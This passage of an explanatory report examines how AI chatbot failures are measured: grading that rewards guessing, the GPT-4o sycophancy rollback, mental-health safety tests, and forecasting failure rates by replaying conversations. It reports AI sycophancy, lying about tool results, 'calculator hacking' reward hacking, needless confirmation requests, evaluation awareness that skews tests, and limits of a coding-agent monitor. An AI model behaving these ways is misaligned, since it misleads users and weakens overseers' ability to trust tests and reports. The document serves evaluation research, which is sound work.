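|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% | +8 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% | +15 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | −4 |

The model o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, with two more right answers per hundred questions, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

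### The argument that grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, most of them at OpenAI, explained this behaviour in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The first part of their argument concerns the initial training on large amounts of text, which teaches a model to produce plausible sentences. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they argue, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this training.

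The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the habit. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns 0, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero, as in a multiple-choice exam without negative marking. Developers who choose models by these scores therefore favor models that guess when unsure.

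Kalai and colleagues propose that mainstream benchmarks, and not only specialist tests of hallucination, should state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for guessing is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 60% sure would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 on average, so it should decline. The threshold also lets a test demand more caution about drug doses than about film trivia.

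Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about artworks and papers that don't exist and others about real but little-known ones. The models were more likely to decline the questions about invented items and tended to answer wrongly about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that models guess about obscure items because their training data contains traces of them, which gives a guess some chance of being right.

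But a penalty only helps a model that can estimate how likely it is to be right. One that is 90% confident in an answer with a 40% chance of being right will still answer, and lose points. Changing the scoring gives developers a reason to make models' confidence more accurate, but doesn't provide a method for doing so.

The argument also fits short questions better than long answers. A model that is unsure of two claims in a 20-claim answer can't simply decline to answer, and has to decide whether to leave those two out or mark them as uncertain. Many of HalluHard's failures also occurred with web search on, when the model had found a real source but added details that weren't in it. Reading more carefully would prevent those errors, although the researchers note that the models often couldn't open the PDF files.

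Developers may also have a commercial reason to build chatbots that guess, since people may prefer a chatbot that always answers to one that declines half their questions, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA. If so, developers would have much the same incentive to build them even if the benchmarks changed. But OpenAI released that model before Kalai and colleagues published their paper, so a developer can choose caution even while benchmarks reward guessing.

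### Whether developers have changed their grading

By then, OpenAI had already changed its training to include impossible tasks, such as ones that relied on a broken tool. OpenAI says it rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it couldn't complete them. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, gpt-5-thinking gave a deceptive answer 9% of the time, compared with 87% for o3.

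The published factual tests have changed less. For the 2026 Instant models, OpenAI describes two measures, the share of claims that are false and the share of answers with at least one false claim. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would get a perfect score on both. These tests therefore reward saying less, which is the opposite weakness from that of the benchmarks Kalai and colleagues criticise. If OpenAI also published the number of correct claims per answer, as it did for GPT-5, readers could tell whether a model had become more accurate or was only making fewer claims.

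OpenAI already corrects for a similar problem in its health tests, where long answers have more chances to earn points. On the main test, it deducts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. It describes no such adjustment for factual errors.

### What a percentage reduction tells a user

OpenAI announced "52.5% fewer" false claims but did not give the starting rate. Products with very different error rates could show the same reduction, as in this example with two hypothetical starting rates and answers that each contain 20 independent claims.

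| False claims, before and after | Answers with an error, before and after |
|---|---|
| 4% and 1.9% | 56% and 32% |
| 0.4% and 0.19% | 8% and 4% |

In both cases the newer model is better, and somebody choosing between the two releases for similar questions should use it. But users of the first product would still find an error in about one answer in three, and users of the second in one in 27. Somebody deciding whether to check a drug dose needs to know the newer model's error rate on questions like their own, with serious errors counted separately.

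A lower error rate may also lead people to check answers less often. Suppose 18% of answers contain an error, and a user checks 80% of all answers and catches every error in those. The user then misses errors in 3.6% of answers. If a new release halves the error rate to 9% and the user, reassured, checks only half of the answers, the user misses errors in 4.5% of them.

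## ChatGPT's responses to people in distress

A grader can often check a factual claim by looking it up. It is much harder to decide whether ChatGPT flattered a user too much, or said the right thing to someone who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. Each reply may look acceptable on its own while the conversation as a whole does harm, and psychiatrists often disagree about the same reply. OpenAI put much more effort into measuring these failures after April 2025, when it released a model that had done well in its tests and withdrew it within days.

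### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong, so they changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, the score that training teaches a model to raise. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which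 had been limiting flattery.

For example, suppose a frank reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user approval has the rest, the frank reply wins by 7.6 to 5.4. If the main signal's weight drops to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 6.6 to 6.4, even though the main signal itself is unchanged.

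The update generally scored well on OpenAI's stored tests, including those of behaviour. In a comparison on a small share of users (an A/B test), people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. No release test measured sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were concerned more about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

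OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over that impression, and later called this the wrong decision. A larger A/B test would only have made the misleading result more precise, because flattery is a failure that many users enjoy.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec already had a section against sycophancy. However, OpenAI had no release test for it. The company promised to add one, to try some updates on volunteers first, and to announce even subtle changes. It also said it would block a release for behaviour or personality problems on qualitative evidence alone, even when A/B test results looked good. That rule would have stopped the April update, but it is hard to apply because testers may feel uneasy about many harmless releases, and OpenAI did not report in its account how often their unease is justified.

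### OpenAI's five steps

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) described a five-step process for conversations that show signs of psychosis or mania, concern self-harm or suicide, or involve a user who has become emotionally reliant on ChatGPT.

1. Define the problem. Staff map the possible harms and write "taxonomies", detailed guides to what these conversations look like and which replies are good or bad.
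2. Begin to measure it, using tests, real conversations and research with users.
3. Validate the definitions with outside clinicians.
4. Mitigate the risks by retraining the model and changing the product. OpenAI also routed sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks.
5. Continue measuring, and repeat.

The sequence resembles Six Sigma, except that OpenAI had to define a bad reply itself, whereas a factory usually starts with a written tolerance. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating real ones or advising on the approach.

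The process led to an update of ChatGPT's default model on 3 October. OpenAI evaluated it in three ways.

| Kind of conversation | Fall in undesired replies, real traffic | Compliant replies on a hard test, before and after | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, by clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 27% and 92% | 39% (677 replies) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% and 91% | 52% (630 replies) |
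| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% and 97% | 42% (507 replies) |

A reply is undesired if it doesn't fully comply with the taxonomies. Each hard test had more than 1,000 conversations, and a language model graded the replies.

### Why the measures differ

On the hard test for psychosis and mania, the share of failing replies fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. On two other measures, the same update reduced failures by 65% and 39%.

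The clinicians found the smallest improvement of the three measures, and the difference in baselines probably makes this harder to explain. They compared the update with GPT-4o, while the baseline for the other two measures was the August version of GPT-5. If that version was already better than GPT-4o, the clinicians should have found the largest improvement.

The choice of conversations explains more of the measured improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), staff built the new tests around cases that existing models handled badly, much like the flagged conversations in OpenAI's factual tests. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) show how strong this selection effect can be in *DelusionEval*. They obtained conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots and picked passages in which the chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had behaved badly. In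 those passages, 86.2% of its replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false belief. When the researchers gave the passages to GPT-4o again, the figure was 50.3%. The rate fell by 42% without a new model, though the original chats may also have involved memories and system prompts that the rerun lacked. OpenAI avoided the worst of this bias by running the August model on the finished test instead of counting its original failures.

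The graders differ too. OpenAI used its taxonomies both to train the model and to score it, so the model may have learned to satisfy them in ways a clinician wouldn't value, such as adding a helpline number to an otherwise poor reply. The clinicians' ratings show the smallest gains, but they are better evidence that the replies improved.

Even OpenAI's automated tests of similar behaviour give different estimates of the improvement. The addendum reports that compliance rose from 87.4% to 93.3% in conversations about the intent to self-harm, and from 80.5% to 89.0% on requests for self-harm instructions. Failures therefore fell by 47% and 44%, compared with 61% on the self-harm test in the table above. Accuracy on SimpleQA's factual questions also fell from 46% to 44%, possibly because of the update.

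### When clinicians disagree

OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of replies. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because two people who each approved 70% of replies at random would agree on 58% of them.

If every reply has a correct rating, clinicians' mistakes make any improvement look smaller, as an automated grader's do. Two clinicians who each rate 85% of replies correctly, with independent errors, would agree on about 75% of replies. If the true failure rate fell from 40% to 10%, a 75% reduction, their ratings would show a reduction of only 49%. Such random error could account for much of the gap between the clinicians' figures and the others.

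But there may be no single correct rating. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on mental health. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, indicating very poor reliability. The researchers attribute this to principled disagreement about what an AI should do, which better training of the raters would not remove. For instance, one psychiatrist might want a chatbot to ask directly about suicidal thoughts, while another wants it to pass the user to a human immediately.

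Their case would be stronger if each psychiatrist had rated some replies twice, because otherwise it is hard to know how much of the disagreement was inconsistency. Averaging several raters reduces random error, though by the standard formula it would take 10 to 42 psychiatrists per reply to raise these correlations to 0.8. But if the psychiatrists disagree on principle, the average is a compromise that perhaps none of them would endorse, and the failure rate depends on whom the developer hires.

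OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a test, released in September 2026, that grades responses on narrower questions. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, the test has 1,215 synthetic conversations, over half of them not acute. Two specialists independently wrote criteria for each conversation, a third reviewed them, and each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. Graders are more likely to agree on "asks whether the user is safe now" than on "responds well", but specialists can still disagree about which criteria to include and how to weight them. Diario TI also notes that OpenAI built the test, used its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader and published the results.

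### Finding one message in 10,000

Measuring failures in real traffic requires finding the relevant conversations first. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It estimated that 0.05% of messages showed possible signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

Suppose one message in 10,000 qualifies, and a detector catches 99% of qualifying messages (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99.9% of the rest (its specificity). In a million messages, it would produce these results.

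| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying messages | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Other messages | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 1,099 alerts, or 9%, are correct. If five in every 10,000 messages qualified, about a third of the same detector's alerts would be correct. In a footnote, OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases.

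Simply counting alerts would make the condition look eleven times as common as it is. An analyst can subtract the expected false alarms, but must know the detector's specificity very precisely. If the specificity is 99.89% and the analyst assumes 99.9%, the corrected estimate is twice the true rate.

Missed cases are even harder to count, because in this example someone reading the messages that the detector did not flag would find about one genuine case per million. A developer can instead estimate sensitivity on a labelled test set, but only for the kinds of message it includes.

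A second check can remove many false alarms. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which lets an adult user name someone for the company to notify if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*, trained staff review each case before ChatGPT notifies anyone, and OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour.

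A developer can also require stronger evidence before sending an alert, but the detector will then miss more people. With 80% sensitivity and 99.99% specificity, 44% of alerts would be correct, but the detector would miss 20 qualifying messages in a million instead of one. Missing a message can have very serious consequences. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) reported on testing in which the alerts meant for parents did not work.

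### When the definition changes

OpenAI warned that its taxonomies and methods would keep changing, so later measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones". Broadening a definition can substantially lower the measured failure rate of an unchanged model. For example, suppose a model gives undesired replies in 100 of 1,000 conversations that meet the current definition of a mental health emergency. If the developer then broadens the definition to include 1,000 milder conversations, and the model fails in 20 of them, the failure rate falls from 10% to 6% even though the number of counted failures rises from 100 to 120.

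The remedy for a change of definition, as for a change of grader, is to apply the new one to the old model as well. OpenAI did this in October 2025 by running the August model on two tests that hadn't existed when that model launched.

An average score can also hide worse performance on rare types of case. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) examined 332 mental health conversations in HealthBench, an earlier OpenAI test. Postpartum depression accounted for 26.8% of them, suicidal crisis for 4.5% and psychosis for 0.9% (three conversations). A model could therefore become much worse at handling psychosis while its average score barely changed. The researchers recommend reporting each type of case separately and repeating the analysis whenever the model or grader changes.

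### Failures that develop over a conversation

A request that is harmless at the start of a conversation may be dangerous after the user has described wanting to die. The user may also have described this days earlier, in a different conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to connect such signs within a conversation. To connect them across conversations, a separate model writes "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier signs of serious risk. The system keeps these notes for a limited time.

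OpenAI reported that in tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, but if these are relative increases in safe responses, at least a third of the earlier responses in the tests with the 52% gain were unsafe, since the new share can't exceed 100%. The tests deliberately used difficult cases. The summaries of users' histories scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained errors about a vulnerable person.

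Moore and colleagues measured the effect of long conversations by giving each model a real conversation up to a certain message and grading its next reply. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added the 350 preceding messages. A test that starts every conversation afresh would not detect that increase.

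Another model wrote the earlier replies, so the test measures whether a model will continue a harmful conversation, not whether it would have started one. The grader matched human judgements only 77.9% of the time.

Long conversations also give a model more chances to fail. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported OpenAI's claim that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. At 99%, a conversation with 50 responses would have about a 40% chance of at least one lapse if lapses were independent. Lapses probably cluster, as factual errors do, so fewer users would see any, but some would see several in a row.

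### Independent tests

The largest independent test supports OpenAI's claim of progress. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and 157 simulated users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for the older GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newer models almost never endorsed suicide. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, which lacks the consumer apps' safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised data on real use, which made the simulations more realistic but also made the study partly reliant on the companies.

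Most of the remaining failures were less obvious. Models still helped with a farewell note or a story about suicide when the details suggested that the user was at risk. "Models aren't great at detecting that," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios (*Study*, 2026).

ChatGPT's failure rates have risen between some releases and fallen between others. In Moore and colleagues' test, which OpenAI partly funded, the rate of delusional behaviour rose from 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo to 50.3% for GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) found that GPT-5 replied harmfully to 12% of self-harm prompts, GPT-5.1 to 44% and GPT-5.2 to 29%. That study's main comparison favours a commercial mental health chatbot, Ash, so its figures need independent confirmation. Still, a rise as large as the one from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is a reason to test every release, including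 minor ones.

Failures involving teenagers may need to be counted separately. In October 2026, the advocacy group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

### How many people are affected

Critics also dispute OpenAI's estimates of how common these crises are. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times investigation that found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Clinicians told the newspaper that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. That range and OpenAI's 0.07% aren't directly comparable, because the clinicians were estimating how many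 people are vulnerable, while OpenAI counted those who showed signs of an emergency in a given week.

Hospital records provide only a limited check on OpenAI's figures. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* estimated a prevalence of 0.013% among patients diagnosed with psychosis, and described this as converging with OpenAI's figures. But OpenAI's 0.01% is a share of messages, not patients, so the resemblance is probably a coincidence. The records also miss any patient whose doctor never asked about chatbots.

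OpenAI has mostly replied to such criticism by saying that newer models respond better, and independent tests broadly support this. Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens* reports that Adler argued in the New York Times, a day after OpenAI published its October 2025 figures, that the company still wasn't doing enough. With this many users, newer models can respond better and still fail many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million people if ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. As with its factual tests, OpenAI gave no starting rate for the 65% reduction in undesired replies. If 20% of these people had been receiving an undesired reply, 84,000 a week would still receive one after the October update, and if 2% had, 8,400 would.

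## Forecasting a chatbot's failure rates before release

A failure rate measured in real use comes too late to affect the decision to release a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026 by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a way to estimate the rates in advance. They replay past conversations with the new model and count its failures. Many of the forecasts were close, but one was badly wrong, and overall they were no better than assuming that the rates would stay the same.

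### Replaying old conversations

Suppose a user has exchanged several messages with GPT-5.2. The researchers pick one of the user's messages at random, keep the conversation through that message and delete the rest. The unreleased GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply. Repeating this over many conversations shows how the new model would answer ordinary users.

An automated search checks the new replies for kinds of failure that aren't on OpenAI's list, and the researchers add any that matter. For each category, they then freeze the instructions for a grader, a language model that labels the replies. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast for that category. If OpenAI releases the model, the same graders label its replies to users, and the researchers compare the share flagged with the forecast.

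The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four reasoning models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered 20 categories of failure. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the rest concerned deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. The study excluded business accounts and any conversation with an attached file.

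The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before its release. In April, after the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts. They did this one day before anyone on the team inspected the production data, so the final forecasts were still blind to the outcome. They applied the method to the earlier models only in retrospect.

### How accurate the forecasts were

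OpenAI's usual tests use hard prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These tests cover nine of the categories, which gives 27 changes in failure rate over three releases. Of these changes, 13 were by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13, and the hard prompts correctly predicted 7.

Three of the hard prompts' six misses were in one category, extremism. No model failed on any of those prompts, so the test could not predict whether the failure rate would rise or fall. Without extremism, replay scores 9 out of 10 and the hard prompts score 7 out of 10. Replay's correct answers on extremism are also based on only a few cases, because extremist replies were so rare (at most 4.6 per 100,000).

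Replay can also forecast the rates themselves. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
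| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Replay correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools, such as inventing the result of a search, would roughly triple. But it also predicted that calculator hacking, a deceptive use of the web browser, would nearly disappear. Instead, the rate of calculator hacking tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

The April changes made at least one forecast less accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because other safeguards would stop some violations. The real rate was 63, and the revised forecast of 37 was further off than the original.

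OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, such as 15 per 100,000 for a true rate of 10. Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2 would have been about as accurate, with a median error also of about 1.5, calculated from the paper's figures.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts. The correlation is high mostly because common failures stay common and rare ones stay rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, it is about 0.88 for forecasts made by replay and 0.87 for forecasts that assume no change.

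The researchers had registered a formal comparison of the two. If a grader finds K failures in N replies, a forecast rate p scores

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

A lower score is better, because it means the observed count would be less surprising if the forecast were right. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, so if neither method were better, replay would do at least this well by chance about two times in three. A few categories dominate the average. Replay gained a great deal on lying about tools, lost about as much on fabricated facts, and lost more on calculator hacking.

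Replay did better where rates changed most. Its forecasts were closer than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change. Replay was also more accurate than estimates from the hard prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they don't count it as confirmation.

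To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the right ones, any large difference from the real rates had to come from the replay software. Most of the largest errors came from that software. The researchers suspect that it generated replies differently from ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since fixed. With a perfect copy of ChatGPT's software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

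That is encouraging, but when OpenAI published estimates for the next release, GPT-5.5, in April 2026, it called the method "still experimental" and warned of significant biases. Replay suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms, perhaps because a correct reply can look invented without the details it was based on.

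### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 was the first release to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Replay badly underestimated the rate of this behavior in GPT-5.4. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to measure.

A set of prompts collected from past failures could easily miss calculator hacking, because OpenAI knew of no earlier model that did it. Replay needs no example of the failure, because the new model's own behavior shows up when it responds to ordinary requests from old conversations. The researchers' automated search of GPT-5.1's replayed conversations found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have known about the problem before release.

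This is one success in one attempt. A search that detects only one in twenty new kinds of failure would have a 5% chance of the same result, so at the usual 95% confidence level, the sensitivity of this search could be anything from 5% to 100%. The case was also easy, because the researchers already knew about calculator hacking and it was the most common deceptive behaviour in any of the releases they studied.

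The search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of failure. Williams and colleagues take this as evidence that no new kind occurs in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. A failure at that rate would occur about 20 times in the 700,000 conversations they sampled, and almost certainly at least ten times. But the calculation assumes that the search always finds a kind of failure that occurs ten times, and one known success isn't enough to show that it does.

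A more informative test is to hide a known category of failure and see whether the search still finds it. OpenAI did this with its monitor for the coding agents its staff use. The monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. After OpenAI removed a category from the monitor's instructions, the monitor still gave 95% of that category's severity-3 cases at least a 2. But it gave fewer than half of them a 3, and staff mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. The monitor would therefore probably give a new kind of serious failure at least a 2, but staff might not review it.

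### Rates that change without a new model

Williams and colleagues also tracked failure rates from week to week while the same model was in use. In the typical category, the rate varied more within a single deployment than from one release to the next. The largest differences were still between releases.

Several things could cause this. OpenAI changes the system prompt and other settings during a deployment, and users ask for different things in December than in term time. Some of the variation is probably chance. GPT-5.2's sample was about 200,000 conversations over seven weeks. If they were evenly spread, a failure rate of 10 per 100,000 would produce about three cases a week, and a week with one or five would not be unusual.

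Week-to-week variation in an unchanged model's failure rate, whatever its cause, makes simple before-and-after comparisons much less convincing. If the model fails in 20 replies per 100,000 in some weeks and 40 in others, a company that compares a bad week for the old release with a good week for the new one could report a 50% reduction even if the new release is no better.

For the same reason, readers would need the weekly rates before and after OpenAI's October 2025 update to judge how much of the reported 65% fall in undesired replies came from the new model. A staged release avoids this problem by running both versions at once, and replay does so by giving both the same old conversations. Replay may therefore be more useful for comparing two models than for forecasting the exact rate of either. For forecasts, the researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available.

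### Evaluation awareness

Even a representative set of prompts can give misleading results if the model recognises that it is being tested, because it may then behave differently. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. According to Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, it has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

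Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 could recognize a test. A separate copy of the model read each finished conversation and judged whether it was a test. Other copies searched the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before replying) for statements that this was an alignment test and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how others oversee or grade it.

| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
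|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Model reasons about oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |

The detector's false alarms in real conversations came mostly from users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The traditional tests contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

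Replayed conversations look like real ones, but the comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage. The traditional tests included a mathematics competition and sets of programming problems, which are easy to distinguish from casual chat. They did not include OpenAI's hard prompts, which also come from real conversations and, according to OpenAI, generally don't have this problem. Replay's advantage over the hard prompts must therefore come mostly from using a representative sample.

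The problem is getting worse for traditional tests. The news site Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that this limited what it could conclude from its own tests. A newer model might also notice signs of replay that GPT-5.2 missed, so developers will have to repeat the comparison for each release.

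### Coding agents and public conversations

Replay is harder for coding agents, which may run hundreds of commands in one task, each depending on the result of the last. Letting an unreleased model run those commands on live systems could cause the damage that OpenAI wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 make up a realistic result for each command. GPT-5.4 could consult the original session and a database of past results, run some commands in a copy of the code from the time of that session, and read from network services without changing anything.

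To check how realistic the simulated sessions were, the researchers gave another copy of GPT-5.4 a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. The simulated session passed as the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, where 50% would mean the judge was guessing. However, the judge and the simulator were the same model, so the judge may have missed the same flaws that the simulator did.

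The researchers applied this method to about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff to estimate how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. OpenAI found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though almost always in minor ways, such as sometimes taking action when the user had only asked a question. The rate of severity-3 misbehaviour was 0.01% for both models. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, the failure rates roughly matched the real ones. They did not compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with that model's later behaviour, which would be the stronger test.

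Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users agreed to make public in return for free access to ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues ran tests on 100,000 of these conversations and found an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly picked the better of two models 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

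The old conversations even produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one. But WildChat is a poor match for current use, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in six categories connected with agents' work than in the others. (This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 that they give for all misalignment categories, which include those six, so they may have calculated the two figures differently.)

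Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, which no company could do with private data. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of shared models in the same order. This agreement is surprising because Petri is designed to find severe misbehaviour. They suggest that both methods may mostly be measuring ordinary failures.

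### Extrapolating to rarer failures

Replaying a million conversations gives only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. OpenAI doesn't expect its current method to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. To catch rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it. If conversations about weapons are 1% of the total but half the sample, each failure among them should count as a fiftieth of a failure.

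Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from near misses, which are requests that get a safe reply once but might get a dangerous one on another try. They call the chance of a dangerous reply the request's elicitation probability. If the behaviour is producing one exact sentence, they can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word. For a broader behaviour, they have to generate 100 or more replies to the same request and count how many show it.

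A larger set of requests is likely to contain a riskier one. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that depend on the model and the behaviour. If we take logarithms again, −ln(−ln p) rises in a straight line with ln n. They fit the line to the ten riskiest requests in a small test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

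As a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose p(n) is 0.01% for 100 requests and 0.1% for 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. According to the formula, it will fall by another quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

| Requests | −ln p | Probability for the riskiest request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
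| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

The test of 1,000 requests would probably have produced no dangerous replies, yet the forecast is that one request in 100,000 will get a dangerous reply about once in 50 tries. A failure can also be likely even when each request carries little risk. If 100,000 requests each have a 0.001% chance of a dangerous reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 1 − 0.99999^100,000, or 63%.

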